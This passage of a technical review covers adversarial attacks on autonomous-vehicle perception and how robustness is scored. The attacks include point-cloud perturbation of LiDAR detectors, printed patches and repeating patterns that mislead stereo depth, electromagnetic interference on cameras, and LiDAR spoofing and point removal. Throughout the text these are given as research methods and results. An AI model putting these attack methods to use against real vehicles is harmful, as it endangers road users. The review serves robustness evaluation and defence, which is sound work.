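For added points, the search also penalizes the *Chamfer distance*, which is the average distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, summed over both directions. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the same three operations and the same rule for shortening shifts.

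These limits keep the change small, but they don't ensure that a LiDAR could record the result. For example, a sideways shift moves a point off its laser ray. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* therefore requires every generated point to lie on one of the sensor's rays, with at most one point per ray.

The table gives the share of clean mAP that the eight detectors kept on KITTI, in per cent.

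| Detector | Works on | Moving, up to 10 cm | Removing 2% | Adding 164 points, up to 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel-RCNN | voxels | 80.24 | 64.84 | 91.45 |
| Part-A² | voxels | 75.11 | 64.54 | 92.58 |
| SECOND | voxels | 70.80 | 67.92 | 85.50 |
| PDV | voxels | 61.61 | 48.13 | 64.14 |
| PV-RCNN | points and voxels | 49.80 | 63.21 | 90.56 |
| 3DSSD | points | 19.07 | 57.75 | 68.27 |
| PointRCNN | points | 14.44 | 68.49 | 72.86 |
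| PointPillars | pillars | 7.28 | 65.14 | 89.80 |

Removing 2% of the points damaged these detectors more than deleting half the points at random had damaged TransFusion on nuScenes. The attacker can remove points only from objects. In an average nuScenes scan, 2% is 680 points, enough to erase about 40 distant cars with 16 points each.

PDV did worst when points were removed or added, probably because it uses the number of points in a box to estimate its confidence. Letting added points move further did not always strengthen the attack, since they could move away from where they did the most harm.

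### Why voxels weaken the attack

Attacks that move points work badly on voxel detectors, so Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that these detectors are as robust as they appear in the results, where they do much better than point-based ones. Most voxel detectors begin by averaging the points in each cell. If a cell holds four points, each contributes a quarter of the average, so all four have the same gradient. The attack therefore moves them together and cannot rearrange them within the cell.

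Points can also leave their voxels. SECOND's voxels are 5 centimetres wide, so a shift of 10 centimetres can carry a point past the neighbouring voxel. The gradient only describes how the loss changes while points stay in their original voxels, so it doesn't account for the effect of crossing into new ones.

The experiments on SECOND show how misleading the gradient becomes. With a limit of 7 centimetres, PGD raised the detector's mAP to 103% of its clean score. When Zhang and colleagues reversed every shift at a limit of 10 centimetres, mAP was 70.80% of the clean score, down from 93.77% with the original shifts, which were therefore clearly not following the loss. When they widened the voxels to 20 centimetres so that fewer points crossed a boundary, the original direction did more damage, leaving 89.55% of the clean mAP against 101.78% in reverse.

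The table above uses the reversed shifts for voxel detectors, but even these understate how vulnerable the detectors are. Shifts computed on PointRCNN and applied to SECOND left it with 49.77%, compared with 70.80% under the reversed shifts. The 70.80% is therefore an upper limit on SECOND's robustness at this budget, and the gap between voxel and point detectors is smaller than it appears in the table.

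PointPillars also groups points into cells, but it did worst. Zhang and colleagues traced this to its inputs for each point, which include the point's offsets from the centre of its pillar and from the average position of the pillar's points. A version that used only absolute coordinates and echo strength kept 64.25% of its clean mAP, compared with 7.28% for the full version. Changing the width of the pillars made no consistent difference.

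### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can only query the model can choose changes with a genetic algorithm, which improves a collection of candidate attacks over many generations. *LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses this method. Each candidate is a set of extra points near the target object. A simulated LiDAR scans the points, and the program scores the candidate by the detector's response, the distance from the points to the object and the distances between the points. To produce the next generation, the program favours the best candidates, combines their coordinates and makes random changes.

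The program then refines the result by *simulated annealing*. It tries small changes and sometimes accepts one that makes the attack worse, so the search does not get stuck. Under the usual rule, the chance of accepting a change that worsens the score by Δ is e^(−Δ/τ), where the temperature τ falls over time. A change that worsens the score by 0.05 has a 61% chance of acceptance at τ = 0.1 and less than 1% at τ = 0.01.

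LiDAttack keeps the added points within 0.2 metres of the object and limits the adversarial shape to 0.1% of the object's volume. The attack either hides a vehicle from the detector or makes the detector misclassify it, with a reported success rate of up to 90% against PointRCNN, PointPillars and PV-RCNN++.

### A common interface

Published attack programs usually depend on one detector's code, which makes it laborious to run the same attack on another. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) separates the attack program from the model, which runs in its own software container and answers three kinds of request: */info* returns facts such as the input shape and number of classes, */forward* returns predictions, and */gradient* returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Black-box attacks use only the predictions, while white-box attacks also request gradients.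 A small adapter converts each dataset to a common format. This design standardises how data reach the attack program and how that program queries the model, for both detection and segmentation. It doesn't fix attack budgets, and whoever connects a model still supplies its loss and preprocessing, so two people could connect the same detector and obtain different gradients.

With shifts of up to 10 centimetres on KITTI, SECOND kept 65.48% of its clean mAP and PointPillars kept 10.59%, close to what Zhang and colleagues had found. A search based on LiDAttack, with 20 added points and at most 1,000 queries per object, lowered SECOND's mAP from 70.43 to 52.51.

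The segmentation results of Gkillas and colleagues contradict their description of white-box attacks as an upper bound on the risk. They attacked LENet, a range-image model with a clean mIoU of 64.7 on SemanticKITTI. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, PGD lowered its mIoU to 38.3, while Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients, lowered it to 19.5. The PGD score therefore greatly overstates how well LENet withstands an attack of that size.

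### Four detectors, five attacks

In July 2026, researchers at the University of Wuppertal compared four LiDAR detectors under five attacks on nuScenes and Waymo Open. The attacks were: moving points, removing points, adding points, LiDAttack, and another method of shifting coordinates, abbreviated NE. CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D divide the scan into voxels, while PillarNeSt and PointPillars use pillars. The detectors also differ in their *head*, the part that produces the boxes. PointPillars adjusts preset boxes, called *anchors*, to fit each object, and the other three don't use anchors.

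The table shows how much of its clean AP each detector lost, in per cent.

| Detector | Moving, nuScenes cars | Adding, nuScenes cars | Moving, Waymo cars | Moving, nuScenes pedestrians and cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.5 | 3.9 | 91.0 | 85.8 |
| FocalFormer3D | 38.9 | 7.8 | 88.5 | 81.5 |
| PillarNeSt | 20.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 38.9 |
| PointPillars | 10.0 | 85.4 | 9.4 | 23.9 |

Removing points produced smaller differences between the designs. On nuScenes cars, it reduced the performance of FocalFormer3D by 20.6%, PillarNeSt by 24.6% and PointPillars by 25.9%. NE reduced their performance by 17.5%, 8.0% and 8.6%, respectively, while LiDAttack had almost no effect on any detector. Overall, the attacks caused more missed objects than false detections. Among the boxes that still matched, heading errors increased more than position or size errors, which matters because planning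 software uses heading to predict where a vehicle will go.

Distance affected the attacks less than expected. When success was judged by a confidence cut-off of 0.15, most attacks worked better on distant objects, but attacks that shifted coordinates worked about as well within 20 metres as beyond 35. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, by contrast, found that between 5 and 26 metres, cars were generally easier to attack the farther away they were.

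The Wuppertal researchers also conclude that denser scans do not make a detector more robust, because moving points harmed the voxel models more on Waymo Open than on nuScenes. Zhang and colleagues had concluded the opposite because PDV kept 61.61% of its clean mAP on KITTI and 84.37% on Waymo Open. Neither comparison isolates the effect of density. If the Wuppertal researchers used each dataset's standard matching rule, a box that an attack shifted by a metre could still count as a match on nuScenes but not on Waymo Open.

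The researchers mainly claim that voxel detectors are more sensitive to shifted points than pillar detectors, and that detectors without anchors are less robust. The four models they tested cannot separate these effects, because the only detector with anchors, PointPillars, also uses pillars. Moving points caused a loss of 65.5% for CenterPoint and 20.2% for PillarNeSt. Both have the same type of head, so something else must explain the difference. It could be CenterPoint's voxels, but PillarNeSt also has a different backbone, which its developers pretrained. The researchers also trained some of the models themselves and acknowledge that their settings may not have been the best.

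The claim about anchors has even less support. Of the two pillar detectors, the one without anchors lost twice as much performance as the other when the attacker moved points, but less than half as much when the attacker added them.

SECOND has the missing combination of voxels and anchors, and its results contradict the claim about voxels. In both earlier experiments on KITTI, SECOND kept about two thirds or more of its score under shifts of 10 centimetres, while PointPillars kept about a tenth or less. The results for PointPillars are nearly reversed between KITTI and the Wuppertal study. Moving points lowered its score by about 90% on KITTI but only 10% in the Wuppertal study, while adding points lowered it by between 10% and 24% on KITTI and by 85.4% in the Wuppertal study.

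The choice of dataset probably doesn't explain this reversal, because Zhang and colleagues found similar rankings on KITTI and Waymo Open when they moved points. Different attack budgets could explain part of it. Different ways of computing gradients through the grid could also contribute, since SECOND's result changed so much when the shifts were reversed. A clearer test would be to train four versions of one detector, with voxels or pillars and with or without anchors, and keep the backbone, training data and attack budgets the same.

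## Physical attacks on signs, cameras and LiDAR

A physical attacker has to change the scene or the signal that reaches the sensor, and so has much less control over the result than someone who edits the recorded data. A printed pattern's apparent size, angle and brightness change from frame to frame as the car moves, and a false laser echo is detected only if it arrives while the LiDAR is accepting returns. A physical test therefore has to show that the attack works across this variation, not just in one frame.

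### Optimising over random transformations

Early adversarial images often stopped working after a slight change of viewpoint. According to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), this led some researchers to conclude that physical attacks were not feasible. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had already shown otherwise with a method called *expectation over transformation* (EOT). The search optimises one pattern for a whole range of viewing conditions:

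$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*}\mid t(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

Here x is the original image or surface texture, x′ is the altered one, and y* is the wrong class the attacker wants. Each t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in distance or lighting, drawn from a distribution T that the researcher chooses. The first term rewards patterns that produce the wrong class across many transformations. The second penalises visible differences, with weight λ. At each step, the program draws new transformations and averages the gradients over them.

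The logarithm favours patterns that work consistently across views. Suppose one pattern gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 in three views, and another gives it 0.6 in all three. The first has the higher average probability, 0.66, but its average logarithm is −1.54, against −0.51 for the second. The search would therefore choose the second pattern, which succeeds in every view.

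For printed objects, Athalye and colleagues extended T to include camera noise, lighting changes and printer colour errors. In simulation, they tested 1,000 flat patterns, each under 1,000 random transformations, and the classifier chose the intended wrong class 96.4% of the time. The average for 200 simulated 3D objects was 83.4%, with large differences between objects. They then printed two objects and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and a baseball as an espresso in 59. Two objects are too few to estimate how much the success rate changes between simulation and reality. The rate also depends a good deal on the definition of success. If any wrong class counted, the baseball's rate would be 90% instead of 59%.

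A physical success rate is an average over the viewing conditions in T, so rates from two studies with different ranges of distance or angle are not directly comparable. The range also affects how visible the pattern has to be. Athalye and colleagues found that an attack can survive rotations of up to 30° with a smaller change to the image than it needs to survive rotation, shifts and rescaling together. The usual limit in digital tests, 8 brightness levels per pixel, is therefore a poor guide to how large a change a printed pattern needs.

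### Signs and patches

Classic physical attacks on driving perception alter signs or use *patches*, which are printed patterns placed on or near an object. A 2024 survey by Chi, Msahli and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, covers 51 physical attacks and lists what can weaken them: colours lost in printing, imprecise placement, and changes in light, angle and background. Expectation over transformation (EOT) helps with most of these. Some researchers also photograph real signs in several places and optimise the attack over the photographs, which captures lighting that a simple brightness formula would miss.

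Distance limits how well a patch can work, and optimisation cannot fully overcome this. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object w metres wide at a distance of z metres covers 1,000·w/z pixels. A sign 0.75 metres wide then covers 75 pixels at 10 metres and 15 at 50 metres. A 3-centimetre detail on the sign covers 3 pixels at 10 metres and 0.6 at 50 metres, where it blends into its surroundings, so only coarse patterns can work from far away.

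A test should report success by distance and angle. If a patch succeeds in half of all frames, those might be the frames beyond 30 metres, so the car still reads the sign correctly before passing it, or they might be the last frames before the sign, which is worse. Covering part of a sign makes the sign harder to read whatever pattern the cover has, so the test also needs an unoptimised patch of the same size and position as a control, to show how much of the damage comes from the pattern itself. The choice of model also matters. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that earlier work had mostly tested academic models, not the systems in commercial cars.

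### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

A stereo camera estimates distance from two images taken side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one does, and this shift, the *disparity* d, gives the depth:

$$z=\frac{fB}{d}$$

where f is the focal length in pixels and B the distance between the lenses. To find d, the program compares a small area of the left image with areas of the right image at different shifts and chooses the shift with the lowest matching cost C. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, describe what happens on a pattern that repeats every s pixels:

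$$C(x,d)\approx C(x,d+ns)\quad\text{for any whole number } n$$

When a pattern repeats, several shifts between the stereo images fit about equally well, and each implies a different depth. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a baseline of 0.12 metres and an obstacle 12 metres away, the true disparity is 10 pixels. If the pattern repeats every 4 pixels, shifts of 6 and 14 pixels also fit, which would put the obstacle at 20 metres and 8.6 metres.

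In *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026), Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues showed that simple repeating patterns can control the estimated depth of real obstacles without being optimised against a model. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the patterns could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. The researchers attribute the weakness to stereo cameras' pixel sampling and calibration. This fits the formula above, since tiny differences between the two images can decide which of several nearly equal matches is chosen.

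Bhupathiraju and colleagues found similar errors in two classical matching algorithms (BM and SGBM), three neural networks (PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch), a model that fuses stereo with LiDAR, and a second commercial camera, the Intel RealSense D435. Existing defences did not work. Their own defence uses the similarity scores from the matching step to detect ambiguous patterns and suppress the false depth.

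The same error can occur without an attacker, which is why Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, calls it a safety problem. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) gives stripes on a fence as an example. Fences and railings would make a sensible corruption test for stereo models, but none of the corruption suites described earlier includes them.

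An earlier result seems to suggest the opposite. Xing and colleagues found that patches with a simply repeated texture barely affected RAFT-Stereo, a neural network, which estimated a distance of 7.1 metres for a patch 7 metres away. Patches with regular gaps between the repeats had a larger effect.

| Patch at 7 m | Depth estimated by RAFT-Stereo |
|---|---|
| Simple repetition | 7.1 m |
| Horizontal gaps | 7.2 m |
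| Vertical gaps | 12.7 m |
| Both | 14.1 m |

They also report that an older repeating texture, printed as a patch, failed against a RealSense camera, the make that Bhupathiraju and colleagues misled with simple patterns. Bhupathiraju and colleagues did not test RAFT-Stereo, and the patterns also differed. A matching network that takes in a wide area around the patch may also be able to use the patch's edges to resolve the ambiguity. "Repeating pattern" is evidently too loose a description of an attack. In Xing and colleagues' experiments, the effect was weaker close to the camera, and patches with gaps in only one direction worked only at certain angles.

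Lighting can also change which attack looks strongest. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tests its patches on KITTI, in CARLA and on a vehicle with industrial stereo cameras, and measures *D1-all*, the share of pixels whose disparity is clearly wrong. In low light, its own attack could push D1-all above 0.4, while attacks that optimise every pixel stayed close to 0. A low-light test that used only attacks of the latter kind would therefore have made the model look robust.

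### Interference inside the camera

An attacker can also disturb the camera rather than the scene. Electromagnetic interference can corrupt data between the image sensor and the processor. Each pixel of a typical sensor records only red, green or blue, in a fixed pattern, and the camera sends the image row by row. If interference destroys a row, the software assigns the wrong colours to the values it receives, and strips of false colour appear across the picture.

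Liao, Yan and colleagues, in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025), simulate the strips by swapping colour values between neighbouring rows. To check the simulation, they compared 300 real attack images, made from 100 photographs at three levels of interference, with simulated copies that had the same number of strips in the same places. Detectors lost similar amounts of mAP on both sets, with no statistically significant differences (p between 0.37 and 0.95). This doesn't prove that the two are equivalent, but the losses also followed the same trend across models. The check covers the strips' appearance but not how many a moving car's camera would record, because the simulation copied that number from the real images.

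They then applied the strips to 10,000 road images from the BDD100K dataset, using 1 to 6 strips for mild attacks, 7 to 12 for moderate and 13 to 20 for severe. The table shows results for A-YOLOM, which had the highest detection scores on clean images of the three models they tested.

| Task and condition | No attack | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection by day, mAP | 0.829 | 0.727 | 0.513 | 0.327 |
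| Detection at night, mAP | 0.787 | 0.676 | 0.487 | 0.299 |
| Detection in city streets, mAP | 0.812 | 0.739 | 0.530 | 0.348 |
| Detection on highways, mAP | 0.782 | 0.622 | 0.379 | 0.240 |
| Drivable area by day, mIoU | 0.907 | 0.884 | 0.834 | 0.782 |

Under severe attack, detection kept 39% of its clean score by day and 38% at night, so darkness barely increased the damage. The type of road mattered more. Detection kept 43% on city streets and 31% on highways, perhaps because vehicles on highways are farther away and a single strip can cover a whole vehicle. The score for finding the drivable area fell much less, to 86% of its clean value. A road fills much of the image, so a few strips leave most of it visible.

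Liao and colleagues split the images at random into four groups, one per severity level, so each row of the table compares different images. This hardly matters for daytime, which has thousands of images, but the rain category has only 738, or about 185 per level, so small differences between weather types may be due to chance. Testing every image at every severity level would have avoided the problem without requiring more images.

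A camera can also suffer passive damage. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies lens scratches and criticises earlier work on camera stickers and added optics for treating the effect as a pattern laid over the image. A scratch's effect depends on the light that falls on it, so a fixed overlay that looks right at noon could be quite wrong under oncoming headlights.

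### False and missing LiDAR returns

In *spoofing*, an attacker shines a laser at a LiDAR receiver, which accepts the light as an echo and records a false distance. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of 19 physical attacks on LiDAR, distinguishes spoofing from attacks with reflective objects and attacks with specially shaped objects. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses mirrors, which belong to the reflective group, to redirect the LiDAR's own beam and so add or remove objects without a separate laser. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) alters LiDAR output with electromagnetic interference instead of light.

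LiDAR spoofing can add points that look like an object (*injection*) or suppress the points of a real one (*removal*). *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) explains that injection mainly threatens older models. Injecting a recognisable shape requires knowing where the LiDAR is scanning at each moment, and many newer LiDARs prevent this by randomly varying the timing of their pulses. Removal needs less precision, so it can also threaten newer sensors. Some of these also check a pattern in the returning pulses, a feature called *pulse fingerprinting*, but Sato and colleagues still removed over 96% of the points within an area 20° wide and 16° high on three commercial LiDARs. They tested on a vehicle moving at up to 60 kilometres per hour, whereas earlier experiments had not exceeded 5.

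"Removal" is a slightly misleading term for some of these attacks. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes how jamming replaces real returns with nearly random ones, which no program can distinguish from legitimate points using the point cloud alone. A simulation that only deletes points gives the detector an empty patch where a real attack might leave noise.

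### ATLAS

*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that applies simulated spoofing to whole driving sequences. It uses 195 sequences from Waymo Open's validation data in twelve variants, for a total of more than 460,000 scans. The attacker knows nothing about the detector. Each sequence alternates between 32 clean scans and 32 attacked ones (3.2 seconds of each), so the test also shows how models with memory react when an attack starts and stops.

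Six variants inject a phantom vehicle. The program takes the recorded points of a real vehicle from another scene, places them on the road ahead and keeps only those the LiDAR could see, discarding any behind existing objects. The variants combine three point counts (100–200, 300–500 and 500–1,000) with two kinds of movement. The phantom either keeps a constant position relative to the car or stays at a fixed location on the road, like a parked vehicle.

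The other six variants remove points from a sector 10° to 60° wide, centred on a real vehicle. Zhang and colleagues used hardware measurements by Sato and colleagues to set the share of points removed and the chance that the attack misses a scan altogether. Missed scans don't count towards the success rate.

An injection succeeds if any predicted box overlaps the phantom's box with an IoU of at least 0.7. A removal succeeds if no predicted box reaches that IoU with the real vehicle's box. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of targets on which the attack succeeds, so lower is better for the detector. ATLAS also reports mAP, which barely changed under injection for most detectors. The injection column below is for the hardest fixed-location setting.

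| Detector | Frames used | Clean mAP | Injection ASR | Removal ASR, 10° | 20° | 40° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LoGoNet (with cameras) | 1 | 68.6 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
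| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Widening the sector beyond 20° did not make the test harder, because the simulated attack removes every point in a 20° sector but only 90% in one of 50° or 60°. A car with 300 points disappears completely at 20° but keeps about 30 points at 50° or 60°, which is often enough for a detector. The 20° test therefore mostly measures whether a detector can find a car that has no points, so the near-perfect ASR is unsurprising. In the 10° sector, the attack removes 97% of points, but the sector is only 1.75 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres, so parts of a close vehicle fall outside it.

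Phantoms at a fixed location succeeded more often than phantoms that moved with the car. With 500 to 1,000 points, the moving ones had an attack success rate of 0.10 for CenterPoint and 0.39 for MSF-8f. Distance may explain the difference. The program places a fixed phantom 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car in the last scan of an attack, so a car driving at 15 metres per second is more than 60 metres from it when the attack starts. Real cars have far fewer points at that range, so the same number of points makes a more complete-looking vehicle.

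LoGoNet's cameras gave it little protection. In the injection test, the camera images showed an empty road where the phantom was injected, yet LoGoNet's ASR was higher than CenterPoint's. In the 20° removal test, the images showed the real car, but LoGoNet missed it every time. Zhang and colleagues explain that LoGoNet uses images to enrich LiDAR features and does not check whether the data from the two sensors match.

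For most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of the phantom boxes also had confidence scores above 0.7, too high for a simple cut-off to filter out.

### A trade-off between injection and removal

Zhang and colleagues mainly found that detectors with better scores on clean data are more resistant to attacks that remove objects but more likely to detect phantom objects. Across the nine detectors, the rankings for the two kinds of robustness are nearly opposite, with an R² of 0.87.

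Injection ASR is more closely related to the number of input frames than to clean mAP. DSVT, which uses one frame, has almost the same clean mAP as MSF-8f, but an injection ASR of 0.37 against 0.54. CenterPoint-4f has a slightly lower clean mAP than CenterFormer but a higher injection ASR (0.45 against 0.34). Injection ASR is between 0.45 and 0.54 for all four multi-frame detectors, and between 0.32 and 0.37 for all five single-frame ones. However, the four multi-frame detectors are closely related, because PTT and both versions of MSF take their initial proposals from CenterPoint-4f. The nine detectors therefore provide fewer independent comparisons than nine unrelated detectors would.

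Part of the trade-off may come from the scoring, which counts a car as detected only if the box reaches an IoU of 0.7. A detector that places its boxes more precisely will reach this threshold on more phantoms, which raises its injection ASR, and on more of the real cars that keep a few points, which lowers its removal ASR. A typical phantom car detected 40 centimetres to one side misses the threshold and counts as a failed attack, even though a car would still have to brake for it. A real car detected with the same error counts as hidden. Repeating the analysis with a looser threshold would show how much of the trade-off remains.

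### Do detectors learn to accept phantoms?

Zhang and colleagues consider two causes. The first is memory, since later predictions may build on a phantom once it enters a model's history. Their results over time give this only limited support, because the models rely mostly on the latest scan. In the 40° removal test, the attack success rate for CenterPoint-4f rose from 0 to about 0.47 when only the current scan was under attack, and to about 0.9 when all four were. It fell to about 0.15 when the current scan was clean but the other three were still corrupted. PTT's rate fell similarly, from about 0.85 to 0.10, with 31 corrupted frames still in its history.

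The second proposed cause is a training method called *ground-truth sampling*. Developers copy the points of labelled objects from one scan and paste them into others, so that the training data contains more cars and pedestrians. The resulting scans can be physically impossible, for example when a pasted object doesn't hide the wall behind it. An injected phantom can look similar, so a model trained on thousands of pasted cars might detect it as a real object.

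This explanation is plausible, but no experiment in ATLAS trains a detector without pasting. The only related test adds a memory module, Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT), to the start of PHiM. LOT predicts which areas should be occupied and filters out points that don't fit. With LOT, removal ASR fell in all six settings (from 0.868 to 0.823 at 60°, for instance). Injection ASR rose in five of the six, and by 2.4 points on average across all six. Zhang and colleagues take this rise as support for the pasting explanation. They argue that accumulated errors are unlikely to have caused it, since LOT works within a single scan. In their abstract, they go further and say they trace the vulnerability to pasting.

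That is an argument by elimination, and it does not rule out other causes. LOT also raised PHiM's clean mAP from 49.0 to 54.3 (both versions trained on a twentieth of the data), and a more accurate detector would match more phantoms at an IoU of 0.7 regardless of its training data. If all nine detectors were trained with pasted objects, pasting alone cannot explain why some detect more phantoms than others. It would have to interact with something else, such as the use of several frames.

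The missing experiment is to train the same detector with and without pasting and run both versions on ATLAS. *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (2024) compared detectors trained with and without pasting on unfamiliar datasets. It found that pasting reduced accuracy on some classes, including cars when a model trained on Waymo was tested on nuScenes. Pasting can therefore make a detector too dependent on its training data, but those tests contained no phantoms. On ATLAS, the version trained without pasting might also have a lower clean score, so a fair comparison would check that it rejects phantoms without missing more real cars.

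## How a loss of accuracy becomes a robustness score

Testing a detector on the eight corruptions of Kong and colleagues, at three severity levels each, produces 24 scores, plus one on clean data. Researchers reduce these 25 scores to one or two numbers to rank detectors, and the method they choose can reverse the order of two models.

### Drops, ratios and baselines

The *absolute drop* is the clean score minus the score under perturbation, and the *relative drop* is that difference divided by the clean score. A fall from 70 to 49 is an absolute drop of 21 points and a relative drop of 30%. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* reports the share that remains, which would be 70% in this example, and calls it the mAP ratio.

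*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* averages the scores over all corruptions and severity levels, and ranks models by this mean performance under corruption (mPC). It also calls for reporting the clean score and the relative performance under corruption (rPC), which is mPC divided by the clean score. With all three, a reader can tell whether a model does well on corrupted images because it is better in general or because corruption reduces its score less.

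Hendrycks and Dietterich instead compared each model with a fixed baseline model. In Kong and colleagues' version, the *corruption error* (CE) for corruption i, and its mean over N corruptions, are

$$\text{CE}_i=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}(1-\text{Acc}_{i,l})}{\sum_{l=1}^{3}(1-\text{Acc}^{\text{baseline}}_{i,l})},\qquad \text{mCE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CE}_i$$

Acc is the usual score for the task, such as mIoU, AP or NDS, on a scale from 0 to 1, and l is the severity level. The baseline is CenterPoint for detection and MinkUNet for segmentation. A value below 1 means less error than the baseline, and most tables multiply the values by 100. Kong and colleagues also define a *resilience rate* (RR), which compares a model with its own clean score:

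$$\text{RR}_i=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}\text{Acc}_{i,l}}{3\,\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}},\qquad \text{mRR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{RR}_i$$

Since every corruption has the same number of levels, mRR is rPC under another name.

Suppose two models face one corruption, under which the baseline scores 45.

| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Absolute drop | Corruption error | Resilience rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
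| A | 70 | 49 | 21 | 51/55 = 0.93 | 0.70 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 10 | 60/55 = 1.09 | 0.80 |

A has the lower corruption error, while B has the smaller absolute drop and the higher resilience rate. Someone choosing a model to install should pick A, because it is better on both clean and corrupted data. Resilience is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how much of its performance a design loses under corruption. It is a poor basis for choosing a model, because one that scores 10 on everything has a perfect resilience rate of 1.

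The same disagreement occurs in real results. Among Kong and colleagues' five nuScenes detectors, PointPillars has the worst mCE (102.9) but the best mRR (77.2%). CenterPoint-HR has the best mCE (95.8) but an mRR of 75.3%. Averaged over the corruptions, NDS is 33.5 for PointPillars and 37.9 for CenterPoint-HR, so the detector with the best resilience score performs worst on corrupted scans.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that mCE for image classifiers improved from 100 with AlexNet to 76.7 with the newer ResNet-50. They also calculated a *relative* corruption error, which subtracts clean error from corrupted error for both the model and the baseline, then divides the model's result by the baseline's. By that measure, robustness had declined slightly. The newer networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted images mainly because they made fewer mistakes on all images.

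### What the averages depend on

The choice of baseline for mCE can change how models rank. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, which is true if the aim is only to put corruptions of different difficulty on a common scale. But two of Kong and colleagues' segmentation models on nuScenes, CENet and MinkUNet, have almost the same mean mIoU under corruption, 55.7 and 56.4, and their order on mCE depends on the baseline. With MinkUNet as the baseline, CENet has an mCE of 112.8 and looks 13% worse. Recalculating from the same table with CENet as the baseline gives MinkUNet an mCE of 105.0, which makes MinkUNet look 5% worse.

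This happens because mCE averages ratios. If a model has half the baseline's error on one corruption and twice its error on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their mean is 1.25. Swapping the model and the baseline also gives 1.25. CENet and MinkUNet do well on different corruptions (under crosstalk, MinkUNet's error is 73.4 and CENet's is 39.1), so each looks worse when the other is the baseline. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention that even a baseline with 100% error would work. This would avoid the problem, since mCE would then be the model's mean error.

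The mRR depends on how many harmless corruptions a suite contains. On KITTI, wet ground did not lower the detectors' AP, as expected, since it deletes only road points. PointRCNN's AP rose from 70.26 to 71.82, a resilience rate of 102%. Including wet ground raises PointPillars' mRR from 71.4% to 74.9%.

Averages can also hide a large drop under one perturbation. On SemanticKITTI, CPGNet and MinkUNet have similar mRRs, 81.1% and 81.9%, but under crosstalk CPGNet's mIoU falls from 61.5 to 18.5, while MinkUNet's falls only from 62.8 to 58.3. WaffleIron has the highest clean mIoU of all 22 segmentation models on that dataset, 66.0, but drops to 22.5 under crosstalk.

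### Worst-case scores

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* avoids this by reporting the minimum. Its *generalisation ability measure* (GAM) is a model's lowest mIoU or mAP over all corruptions at one severity level, so GAM₃ is the lowest at level 3. Its *reliability measure* (ReM) is the model's lowest score under attack, written with the attack budget as a superscript and the number of steps as a subscript. Applying the same idea to Kong and colleagues' corruptions, with scores averaged over severity levels, would separate the two models above. CPGNet's minimum would be 18.5 and MinkUNet's 32.9, the latter under jitter.

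Using the minimum score across corruptions can hide differences between detectors. DetecBench combines the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions with eight that account for scene depth. Nearly all detectors fail under three of these eight, two kinds of motion blur and a fog. Every detector therefore has a very low GAM₃, although most of the other corruptions leave reasonable scores. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* defends keeping these corruptions because they are realistic. Their realism is a fair reason to worry about the detectors, but GAM₃ still does little to distinguish them. The main findings reportedly also hold with averages, so the minimum mostly adds a warning about these failures.

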